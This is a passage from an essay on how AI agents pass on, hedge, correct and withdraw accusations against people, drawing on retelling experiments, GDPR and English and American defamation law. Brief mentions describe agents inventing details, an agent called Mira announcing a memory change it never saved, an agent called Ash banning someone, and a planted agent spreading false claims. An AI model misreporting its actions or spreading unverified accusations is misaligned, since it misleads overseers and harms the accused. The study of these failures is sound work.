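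That rate is what matters to Vale. Suppose each retelling keeps an accusation 95% of the time and its hedge 50% of the time, independently. After three retellings, 86% of chains would still carry the accusation, but only one in eight of those would still have the hedge. About three in four chains would therefore deliver the accusation without its hedge.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave about 200 people either the original article or a version from the end of a chain, and asked them factual questions. Among those who read the retold version, 88% knew how many residents supported the plan, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed it, the article's only named critic. If a message about Vale lost information in the same way, it might leave out the one colleague who had spoken up for Vale.

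The second study tested certainty more directly. Ten short texts made the same factual points about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts became more assertive, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the five most assertive became less so, by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

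"I have only heard this" would therefore sound too certain by the end of a chain, and a furious supplier's "Vale is beyond doubt a crook" would sound milder. The gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6, so the recipient could hardly tell from the final wording how sure the first speaker was.

These results also count against Krueger and Osler's prediction that bots will exaggerate gossip as they pass it on. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that emotional language weakened too. The most excited of five posts about a job change fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. However, agents on Microsoft Research's platform did invent details when they piled on to another agent, so agents may exaggerate when arguing in a forum even if they don't when passing on summaries.

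Toning a message down can hurt the accuser. One post about the change of job expressed disgust in the language of moral condemnation. After 100 retellings, 4% of its versions still read as disgust and 61% read as hope. Angry posts mostly stayed angry while agents wrote to one another, but the share that read as angry fell from 94% to 59% when an agent rewrote them for a human. Software that passes tenants' complaints to a housing official could similarly make an assault sound less serious than the tenant did.

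People rated the retold texts about sweeteners as more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. For the hedged text, the average credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and readers' average willingness to share it rose from 3.2 to 4.2. If the same is true of accusations, one that loses its hedges will spread more easily.

### What the instructions ask for

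Such losses are not inevitable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task or which step was forbidden, and told each agent to re-issue the complete brief. The agents used five formats, from free prose to JSON, which stores text in labelled fields that a program can read. When a strong model relayed the briefs, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after six hops in every format. Giving each agent some analysis to do as well made hardly any difference.

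A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts. It did best in prose when Zeng told it to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains were far longer than Zeng's, but length can't explain the difference, because many of their hedges disappeared at the first step. The models and texts also differed, but the most likely explanation is the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were told to share the important parts, so they had to leave something out, whereas Zeng's agents had to repeat everything.

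*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 social simulations that used language models, supports this explanation. It repeats an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. Their decline was not statistically different from that of messages passed on by agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though the test narrowly missed significance and a larger experiment might find a difference. Still, the agents in the original game seem to have been accurate largely because the researchers asked them to be.

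An operator can therefore do a lot by telling its agent to include the source, the evidence and whether anyone has checked the claim whenever it repeats an accusation. But the operator can't instruct other companies' agents. If one agent in five drops these details when summarising, only about a third of accusations will still have them after passing through five agents. Zeng's briefs also contained no hedges, so we don't yet know whether strong models preserve "nobody has checked this" as reliably as they preserve a deadline.

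Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In the chains that used the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong name after the third hop. The wrong name survived three more hops in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains. Zeng calls a structured message "a faithful, error-localizing channel, not an error-correcting code". The error did not detectably damage the other facts, but nothing corrected it.

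Zeng planted no errors in the strong model's chains, but a strong model would have had no better way to spot one, because nothing else in the brief conflicted with the wrong name. If the purchasing agent writes "Robert Vale" when the supplier meant Rosa Vale, even careful agents will pass the wrong name on to everyone. Adding the inspector's district and office would give recipients a chance to notice the mismatch.

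### Influence without a claim to qualify

An agent can also pass on the effect of an accusation without repeating any of it. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) studied this in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, using 32 real campaigns to recall elected officials in Taiwan. Three AI agents judged in turn whether an official should be recalled. All three had the same background material, and the second and third also received the previous agent's judgment and reasons. In some runs, the first agent also read ten real social-media comments, most of them in favour of recall.

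The comments moved the first agent's judgment 0.17 towards recall, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour). They also moved the second agent's judgment 0.11 towards recall, although that agent never saw them, and the third agent's 0.08. Yet only 4.9% of the reasons agents gave after reading the comments restated a claim from them. The other reasons were somewhat more negative in tone than they would have been without the comments, and the accompanying judgments also shifted.

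If something similar happened to Vale, the purchasing agent might rank Vale last among the available inspectors and explain that Vale "seems less dependable", without mentioning bribery. There would be no stated accusation to hedge or attribute, and a person who searched the agent's messages for allegations would find none.

More encouragingly, over half of the shift had disappeared by the third agent. Hsu and colleagues found that agents tended to move back towards what their own evidence suggested. However, the prompt told them to treat the previous judgment as "for reference only" and form their own, and every agent had plenty of material on the official. An agent that has heard nothing else about Vale has no other evidence on which to base its own judgment.

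Most of the influence came from the written reasons. When an agent received only the previous agent's judgment and confidence, as two numbers, the average shift in the second and third agents fell from about 0.10 to 0.02. So an operator who wants one agent to review another's view of Vale should give the reviewer the original evidence without the first agent's commentary. Hsu and colleagues also recommend that agents keep a record of where information came from and mark which parts of a message rest on a source.

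### Do hedges protect the accused when they survive?

A hedge may not do the accused much good even if it reaches the recipient. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines. As *There was not, they did not* recounts, these included direct accusations ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), questions ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?") and denials ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"). Both the questions and the denials left readers with a worse impression of the person than a neutral headline did.

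One explanation is that people assume others have a reason for what they say. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue that people who hear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for its premise, and then treat the question itself as a kind of evidence. This inference has some basis, since newspapers rarely deny that a person belongs to the Mafia unless somebody has suggested it.

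Another possibility is that people remember the idea but forget the "not". *There was not, they did not* suggests that a politician who lists the things he did not do may therefore incriminate himself, and would do better to make no comment. That advice doesn't apply to an agent that is already passing on a charge. The recipient will hear the bribery charge anyway, so leaving out Vale's denial would only deprive the recipient of Vale's side.

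A later pair of experiments, reported in *Rape Rumors*, suggests that hedges give a reputation some protection. People read headlines and short articles that presented a rise in sexual assaults at an unfamiliar college as a fact, a rumour, a denied rumour or a proven falsehood. Both the rumour and the denied rumour made readers more worried about the college, but less so than the version presented as fact. The experiments concerned a college, and the same hedges might protect an individual more or less.

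*Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018) found that gossip strongly influenced people's judgments of individuals, even when they knew the gossip was untrustworthy. According to ZME Science, words such as "allegedly" did little to prevent prejudice, and a second experiment found the same pattern and extended it to positive information. But Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Emotions persist* points out that nobody had asked the participants to consider how reliable the information was. An investigator who has to justify opening a case might pay more attention to "allegedly" than someone forming a casual impression.

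AI recipients are not reliably better than human ones. A note that several reports were copies of one story made no significant difference to two of the models that Metales and colleagues tested.

People can also forget a hedge without any retelling. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted, but came to accept it later as they stopped connecting it with the source. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* reports that, across five recent studies, sensational headlines similarly made readers sceptical at first but more inclined to believe as time passed. A buyer who sensibly ignores an anonymous story about Vale in May might remember in October only that there was something about bribes.

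An insinuation may be harder to correct than an openly hedged accusation. In the experiments in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, people kept relying on false information after a correction, and did so more often when the original report had only implied it. "Several sites passed surprisingly quickly after Vale's visits" is literally more cautious than "a contractor says she paid Vale", but the suspicion it raises may be more likely to survive a correction. An agent that has decided to pass on an accusation should therefore state it openly.

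### Can a hedge make an accusation acceptable to send?

Saying only that Vale *might* take bribes doesn't necessarily let the purchasing agent warn other buyers on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a false charge sent to buyers did 9 units of harm and a true one did 1 unit of good, so the agent needed to be 90% sure. Suppose a hedge makes every buyer take the charge half as seriously. The harm of a false charge falls to 4.5, and the benefit of a true one falls to 0.5 because buyers are slower to act on it. The threshold is then 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5), which is still 90%.

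A hedge lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm of a false charge by more than it reduces the benefit of a true one. Even if it halved the harm and left the benefit unchanged, the threshold would still be 0.82. To justify telling buyers about a charge that is 14% likely to be true, the hedge would have to remove about 98% of the harm without reducing the benefit. Nothing in the research on innuendo suggests that hedges have so large an effect.

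This changes when the recipient can investigate. The anti-corruption office would learn from the better message that there is a contractor to find and that nobody has spoken to her. Knowing where to start makes a true charge more useful to the office, and knowing not to rely on the charge yet reduces the harm if it is false. These benefits come mostly from the details about source, evidence and checking, and very little from the word "possibly".

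Hedging may also lead an agent to pass on more accusations, since "there are concerns about Vale" feels like less of a commitment than "Vale takes bribes". If hedging halves the harm of each accusation but the agent passes on three times as many, people like Vale end up worse off.

### A record with separate fields

An agent could store and send an accusation as a record with five fields instead of as a sentence. For the charge against Vale, it might look like this:

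| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | R. Vale, inspector for the northern district, took money from a contractor in March |
| Source | Supplier's agent, 3 May, citing a contractor it has not named |
| Evidence | Hearsay; the contractor reportedly paid Vale herself |
| Status | Sender and inspector identified; no court or disciplinary record found; contractor and Vale not contacted |
| Permitted audience | Anti-corruption office |

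The main advantage of the record is that an ordinary program can enforce rules about it. The program can refuse to store a claim with an empty source field, or to send the record to anyone outside the permitted audience. Writing a program that reliably spots a missing source in free prose is much harder. The operator can also require agents to copy the whole record or leave it out, since copying only the first line harms Vale and leaving the record out does not.

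The record also helps when the purchasing agent looks up Vale six months later. The agent can see that nobody has spoken to the contractor, which a note reading "Vale, bribery concerns" would leave out. It can then tell a repeat of the supplier's story from a new report.

Accuracy is a weaker reason to use such a record. Zeng found that a strong model relayed facts just as well in prose, as long as the prompt asked for precision, and used 26% fewer tokens than with JSON. A small model may do worse with a record at first, because writing the facts into fields is hard for it. Zeng's small model lost about 20% of the facts on its first attempt at JSON, compared with about 4% in carefully instructed prose. It lost fewer after that, so a strong model could fill in the record before weaker ones pass it along, though Zeng did not test this combination.

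An agent that has to fill in a status field may report a check that never happened, so "not checked" and "unknown" must be acceptable answers. Naming the contractor in the source field could expose her to retaliation, so the supplier may have to leave her name out and give it only to an investigator.

Once the record leaves the operator's systems, the operator can only ask others to respect the permitted audience. Another company's agent can read the claim and repeat it in its own words. A digital signature would show whether somebody had altered the record, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying the claim.

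People will also read most records, often after an agent has turned them back into prose. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, anger and anxiety faded most sharply at that last step. It would be safer to show the official the record itself, with any summary beside it. The official may still think worse of Vale even after reading that nobody has confirmed the charge, just as readers thought worse of Bob Talbert after reading a headline that cleared him.

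## Withdrawing an accusation that has already spread

Suppose the purchasing agent tells ten other buyers in May that Vale took money from a contractor, and in June the contractor says she paid nobody. The agent can withdraw the accusation, but this probably won't undo the damage to Vale. Some agents that heard the accusation will never hear the withdrawal, and others will already have hired a different inspector. Even people who hear the withdrawal and remember it may still think worse of Vale.

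### Who hears the correction?

Suppose each agent that learns of the withdrawal, starting with the purchasing agent, has a 60% chance of telling any given agent it passed the charge to. It may fail to tell an agent because it has no record of whom it told, or because it doesn't think the news is worth sending. Then 60% of the agents one hop away hear of the withdrawal, 36% of those two hops away, and about 22% (0.6³) of those three hops away.

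Most of the agents that heard the charge may be several hops from its source. If each sharer tells ten contacts and two of them share it in turn, 10 agents hear the charge at the first hop, 20 at the second and 40 at the third. The table shows how many agents at each hop hear the withdrawal on average, assuming that an agent with a list of recipients tells everyone on it.

| Hops from the purchasing agent | Heard the charge | Hear the withdrawal if nobody has a list | If only the purchasing agent has a list | If every agent has a list |
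|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.2 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 8.6 | 14.4 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 21.8 | 36.4 | 70 |

The purchasing agent's own list raises the number of agents the withdrawal reaches from about 22 to 36, because every later hop depends on the first. Nearly half of the agents that heard the accusation still miss the withdrawal, and the purchasing agent can't contact them directly because it doesn't know who they are.

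Even a complete list can't help with decisions buyers have already made. If a buyer gave Vale's work to somebody else in May, a notice sent in June won't bring it back.

### Why people keep using information they know is false

Withdrawn information often continues to affect people's judgments, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports a classic experiment in which 64 students read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups learned in the next message that the closet was actually empty, and the other learned this near the end. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty.

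The students then summarised the reports and answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the immediate correction made an average of 3.5 references to the paint or gas as if it had been there, and those who had read the late one made 2.7, a difference that was not significant. The third group averaged 1.0. Yet 91% of the students in the immediate group and all of those in the late group remembered the correction.

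This experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction, so it can't show how much the corrections helped. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reran a later version of the study online and included such a group. The correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas.

One explanation for the continued influence effect is that people prefer a complete story to one with a gap. A correction that removes the only cause given for the explosions leaves such a gap. Supplying another cause, such as arson, usually helps, although Connor Desai and Reimers couldn't tell whether it worked better than a plain correction. If buyers suspected Vale because several sites passed quickly, and the agent knows why they passed quickly, it should include the reason in the withdrawal.

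Researchers disagree about how well corrections work. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled studies of misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. Their corrected average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11), which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two different effects. It counted the reduction in false beliefs as positive and the false belief that remained as negative.

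Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the pooled figure to averaging the results of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When Simmons separated the two effects, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48, but people who had read a correction still differed by 0.39 from where they would have been without the falsehood. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in their published *Reply*, estimated the reduction in false beliefs at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a misconception, and said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing.

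The separate figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to withdraw an accusation. They suggest that a withdrawal is worth sending but won't repair all the damage. They don't show that it repairs about half, because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. Other reviews give very different figures for what remains. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found a correlation of only −0.05 across 32 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, while *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis, found a d between 0.75 and 1.06. Simmons warns against relying on any such average, because the studies differ so much.

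### Can a withdrawal clear a person's name?

Most of this research is about events or science, but Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, studied accusations against a person. In three experiments with about 300 people each, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. Depending on the experiment, one statement said he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' tree. Some participants later read a retraction.

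People who read the retracted stories about the affair and the tree liked John about as much as people who had never read them did. After the story about the dog, a small amount of dislike remained. The combined results were inconclusive, and Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small.

This is better news for Vale than the warehouse fire experiment. But *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a kind of experiment in which an accused company fared worse. People read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals and killed fish, then read that no evidence incriminated it, and still tended to agree that it was responsible. Perhaps the retraction failed partly because it left the dead fish unexplained. But that can't be the whole explanation, because John's retractions left both an injured dog and a missing tree unexplained, and only the story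 about the dog had a lasting effect.

People's existing suspicions may also make a correction less effective. Mickelberg and colleagues cite a study in which a corrected allegation about a politician's donations still damaged the politician, but only among supporters of the other party. A buyer who already thinks inspectors are corrupt may be just as reluctant to stop believing the charge against Vale.

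A buyer might also accept that Vale is innocent and still hire someone else. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that corrections can debunk false claims but often have limited effects on attitudes and intentions. Their effects on belief can also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders made these effects last significantly longer, so a second notice some weeks after the first may be worth sending.

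### The Mandela effect among AI agents

False claims can also persist among AI agents. In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* and compared it to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. According to *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), the paranormal researcher Fiona Broome coined the term in 2009 because she and hundreds of others remembered Nelson Mandela, who was still alive, dying in prison in the 1980s.

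In each main trial, one planted agent promoted an invented claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. Each round, the honest agents searched a simulated web, read messages from other agents, and said whether they accepted the claim, rejected it or were uncertain. They also rewrote a private memory note to carry into the next round. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find later.

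Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 540 claims. When simply asked about the claims, the models accepted at most 9%. After ten rounds, between 34% and 96% of the honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The average across the three network layouts was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

In one trial with GPT-5.5, an honest agent changed its mind about a claim that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Rowan, which does not exist. In the first round, the agent's search returned the planted agent's article and two pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It answered that it was uncertain because it lacked independent evidence. In the second round, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, all by agents in the trial, and another agent told it that the claim was true. It accepted the claim and published its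 own article.

Articles did more to spread the claims than messages or memory did. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, agents that could only search the web accepted 85% of the claims. Agents that could only exchange messages accepted 27.5%, and those with only their own memory accepted 6.6%.

After the planted agent stopped posting at round 5, its articles stayed online and the honest agents kept their memories. By round 10, acceptance of its claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both models tested. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show how much longer the claims would have lasted.

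Yu and colleagues then tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B. The first two applied from the start, and the other two began after round 5.

| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Telling agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it | 79.7% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Publishing an article that refutes the claim | 57.1% |
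| Sending every honest agent a notice that the claim is false | 27.8% |

The direct notice worked best, which supports keeping a list of recipients. It quoted the exact claim and reached every agent, whereas agents had to search for the refutation. But the notice also came from the platform, which said it had reviewed the claim and found it false. A notice from the purchasing agent would carry less authority. None of the remedies deleted the false articles, so an agent that received the notice could still find them.

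The claims were about invented things, not real people, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the remedies on any other model. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer claims than Qwen3-8B, but that doesn't mean they would more easily give up the claims they did accept.

### What a duty to correct requires

A sensible rule is for an agent to send a notice withdrawing an accusation when new evidence would have stopped the agent from passing it on. The purchasing agent doesn't have to be sure that Vale is innocent. The contractor may be lying because Vale has threatened her, but her denial still leaves the agent without grounds for warning buyers.

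To send the notice, the agent needs a record of whom it told, when and in what words. A record of where the charge came from doesn't include these details. The agent should also notify the supplier's agent, which may still be telling others. If that agent agrees that the charge was wrong, it should tell its own recipients, because Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation.

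The notice should name the exact claim. "Please disregard my earlier message about an inspector" would leave a recipient with several inspectors on file unsure what to delete. A better notice might read:

"On 5 May I told you that R. Vale, the northern district's inspector, reportedly took money from a contractor in March. I withdraw this. The contractor has since told me that she paid nobody. Please correct your records, reverse anything you did because of my message, and send this notice to anyone you told."

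The notice gives the reason for the withdrawal but doesn't say that Vale is honest, because the agent doesn't know that. If the agent also reported the charge to the anti-corruption office, it should send the office the new evidence but not ask it to delete the case. The office can find out whether somebody pressed the contractor to change her story.

The agent must also change its own memory. If it deletes the charge, it may treat the same story as new when another agent repeats it in August. If it adds "withdrawn" to the old note, a later summary may drop that word. It is safer to remove the charge from the memory the agent consults when someone asks about Vale, and keep a short entry elsewhere that a program checks only when a new accusation arrives. The operator should check that the change was made, because an agent may announce a change, as Mira did, without saving it to its files.

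Finally, the agent has to reverse what it did because of the accusation. It should take Vale off any list of inspectors to avoid and recalculate any ranking that took the accusation into account. If it banned someone from a chat server, as Ash did, it should let them back in. To do this, the agent needs a record of which decisions depended on the accusation. Some decisions can't be reversed, but a buyer that has already given Vale's work to another inspector can at least consider Vale for the next job.

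### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's *Regulation 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, already imposes several of these duties. It applies to information about identifiable people. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The purchasing agent's operator is normally the controller.

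Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purpose it uses them for. An operator that keeps an archive of messages could fairly argue that its record is accurate because the supplier's agent did accuse Vale. That argument is much weaker if the operator uses the record to choose inspectors, because the record then serves as evidence about Vale.

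Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. Under Article 19, the controller must then tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must also tell them who those recipients are. The UK's version of Article 19 has the same wording.

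A man asked Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, who had received his data. During the court proceedings, the company told him that it had gone to customers, including advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people are generally entitled to know the actual recipients, not just such categories. Baker McKenzie's *Court of Justice of the European Union confirms individuals have the right* explains that a controller can refuse only if it cannot identify the recipients, or if it shows that the request is clearly baseless or goes too far. The law firm suggests that controllers keep up-to-date records of the data they share.

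Article 19 requires a controller to notify only its own recipients. But a recipient that is also a controller has its own duty of accuracy, and when it rectifies the data, it must notify its recipients in turn. If every operator complied, the withdrawal would reach all 70 agents in the earlier example.

The exceptions leave a gap, because an operator that kept no list of recipients could say that notifying them is impossible, and so benefit from its own poor records. Vale could answer that keeping a list was one of the reasonable steps Article 5 requires. The GDPR also doesn't protect companies, so a supplier falsely accused of fraud would need another remedy, such as a defamation claim.

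### Does a correction spread the accusation further?

If a notice says that Vale didn't take a bribe, people who missed the accusation will learn that someone made it. Repeating the accusation may also make it more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of people's tendency to rate statements as more truthful when they encounter them again.

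This is a good reason not to broadcast a correction when few people have heard the accusation. Suppose the charge against Vale did one unit of harm for each agent that heard it, and a correction undoes 0.4 units of that. If 70 agents in a network of 1,000 heard the charge, correcting it across the whole network undoes 28 units of harm. But the correction also reaches 930 agents that hadn't heard the charge, and if it harms Vale by more than about 0.03 units for each of them, the broadcast does more harm than good. This could easily happen, since even the headline clearing Bob Talbert made readers think worse of him. If 700 agents had heard the charge, the break-even point would be about 0.93 units, and a broadcast would probably be worthwhile.

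The objection has little force against notices that go only to agents that received the accusation. Research cited by Connor Desai and Reimers found that, among people who have already heard a false claim, corrections that repeat it work better than those that avoid repeating it. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments on the format of corrections, reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, and found that format made little difference as long as the key ingredients were there. They suggest that it may matter more to get corrections to the people most likely to hold the false belief. A list of who received the accusation makes those people much easier to reach.

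### The privacy cost of keeping lists

A list of recipients shows whom an agent contacts and about whom. If the purchasing agent's list leaked, it could reveal that a company had reported Vale to the anti-corruption office, and a corrupt inspector might retaliate. Vale could also try to learn this by asking who the recipients were. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict the right to this information to protect criminal investigations, but a private warning among tenants or employees may have no such protection.

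Many agents already keep copies of the messages they send, and for them a list of who received an accusation adds little new information. The operator can also reduce the risk by limiting the list to a reference number for the accusation, the recipients' addresses and the dates, and by having a separate program send the notices so that the agent never sees the list. The operator can delete each entry once the recipient confirms that it has deleted the accusation, or after a set period if the recipient never replies.

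Deleting the list of recipients early protects their privacy but makes it harder to correct the record about Vale. An agent can largely avoid this conflict by telling fewer people. If the purchasing agent had reported the accusation only to the anti-corruption office, its list would have one entry.

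## Defamation law and people who repeat an accusation

Besides asking buyers to correct their records, Vale could sue for defamation. English and American judges have long mostly refused to excuse defendants on the grounds that they only repeated what they had heard. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and who is legally responsible for its messages is a separate question, so suppose for now that a human buyer received the supplier's message about Vale and passed it on.

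In both countries, Vale must show that the buyer communicated a damaging statement about Vale to at least one other person. Lawyers call this "publication", even if it was one private email. In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013* also requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A company that trades for profit must show serious financial loss. If the buyer told only one friend, who didn't believe it, Vale probably has no claim.

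Section 15 of the Act defines a statement as words or "any other method of signifying meaning", so even a shared list of inspectors to avoid could be defamatory if readers take it to mean that the people on it are corrupt. A buyer who hires a different inspector without telling anyone why has not published a statement.

The two countries differ most over who has to prove whether the charge is true. In England, the buyer has to prove that it is substantially true. In the United States, Vale usually has to prove that it is false and that the buyer was at fault. Suppose the contractor who supposedly paid Vale has died and left no records, so neither side can prove whether the charge is true. The buyer then can't rely on truth as a defence in England, but wins in the United States.

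### The repetition rule

To use the defence of truth in English law, the buyer must prove that Vale takes bribes. Under the repetition rule, proving that the supplier said so is not enough, even if the buyer believed the supplier and named it as the source.

The classic statement of the rule is in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), a House of Lords case about newspaper reports that the police were inquiring into a company's affairs. Lord Devlin said that in libel "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement", and that nobody can escape liability by starting with "I have been told that". So "The supplier says Vale takes bribes" normally counts as saying that Vale takes bribes. The Lords also thought that a reasonable reader would not conclude from a police inquiry that the company was guilty of fraud, so "The police are investigating Vale" may mean only that there is some suspicion.

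In *Stern v Piper* (1996), a newspaper had reported allegations from a document in a pending lawsuit that a man was not paying his debts. It argued that its report was true because someone had made the allegations. According to the case note *Stern v Piper and Others*, the Court of Appeal applied the repetition rule and rejected this defence.

American law begins with the same rule. Under section 578 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, people who repeat a defamatory statement are liable as if they had published it first. The Digital Media Law Project, which wrote legal guides for online publishers, warned them that "you step into the shoes of those whom you quote".

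Without such a rule, anyone could safely ruin a reputation by finding a source to quote. Vale could sue only the first speaker, who might be impossible to find. Repetition can also do more harm than the original statement. In *Roberts v Gable* (2007), Lord Justice Ward of the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier judgment that described the damage done by the original speaker "as nothing" compared with that done by the newspaper that repeated the statement.

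The first speaker may have to pay for some of that later damage too. Swan Turton's *The Victoria Beckham slander case* describes a claim by shop owners who said Beckham had told three customers that an autograph on sale there was fake. Newspapers spread the story, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal allowed the owners to rely on the press coverage in claiming for lost business. So a buyer who tells someone likely to repeat the charge may also be liable for harm caused by the repetition.

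Hedging an accusation gives only limited protection. English judges distinguish saying that someone is guilty from saying that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008). Reasonable grounds for suspicion are easier to prove than guilt, but hearsay can't prove either. In *Shah v Standard Chartered Bank* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a bank couldn't show reasonable grounds for suspicion by relying on what someone else had told it. According to the case report reproduced in *Defamation* (2007), a legal blog, the bank had to show that there really were grounds to suspect the claimants, and an honest and reliable source was not enough. A buyer who writes "There are reasonable grounds to suspect Vale" therefore needs evidence about Vale, such as payments or odd inspection results.

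Including Vale's denial may help more, because judges consider the whole message when deciding what it means. In a 2016 case summarised by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the High Court rejected the idea that a judge should first read a reported allegation as a statement of guilt and only then weigh the denials against it, because it found that approach artificial.

The obvious objection to the repetition rule is that "The supplier says Vale takes bribes" may be both true and useful. Voters might want to know that two factions of a party are accusing each other of theft, whichever is right. Lord Justice Simon Brown, whom Ward quotes, admitted that one might wonder why an accurately attributed allegation is defamatory at all. In a later case he answered that it would be a fiction to say that such reports cannot harm anyone's reputation, and the research on innuendo supports him.

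This answer shows that accurate reports can do harm, but not that the harm always outweighs their value. English law deals with that question separately. The repetition rule only determines what a defendant must prove to rely on truth as a defence. A defendant who can't prove the accusation may still have another defence, depending on why they repeated it, to whom and in what words.

### Warnings to people who need to know

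One such defence, qualified privilege, protects even a false statement if the speaker had a legal, social or moral duty to make it or a legitimate interest in doing so, and the recipient had a corresponding interest in receiving it.

In *Watt v Longsdon* (1930), a company director named Longsdon received a letter from a manager abroad that accused a colleague, Watt, of drunkenness, dishonesty and sexual immorality. Longsdon asked for confirmation, but before any came he showed the letter to the company's chairman and then to Watt's wife, an old friend. The accusations were false. The Court of Appeal held that privilege covered showing the letter to the chairman, who was responsible for the company's staff, but not showing it to Watt's wife. She had good reason to want to know, but Longsdon had no duty to bring her an uncorroborated story.

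The same reasoning would probably protect a buyer who reports Vale to an anti-corruption office. It might also protect a buyer who warns a few others who are about to deal with Vale, since they have some interest in knowing whether an inspector takes bribes, but that is much less certain. It almost certainly wouldn't protect a post on a public forum.

A speaker loses the privilege by acting with malice. In *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), the House of Lords said malice means misusing the occasion, for instance out of spite, or saying something one doesn't believe. Carelessness isn't enough. Lord Diplock allowed an exception for someone who has a duty to pass on another person's accusation without endorsing it. A buyer who thinks the charge against Vale is only 14% likely to be true could therefore still report it to the office, as long as they don't claim to believe it.

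A separate form of privilege covers fair and accurate reports of certain public proceedings. In *Curistan*, a member of Parliament linked a Northern Irish businessman to the IRA's "dirty money", and the trial judge held that the *Sunday Times* had privilege for the parts of its article that reported the speech. The 2013 Act extended this protection to fair and accurate summaries of documents made public by courts or governments anywhere in the world. A buyer who accurately summarises a published judgment convicting Vale is therefore in a much stronger position than one who summarises the supplier's message.

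### Reporting that an accusation exists

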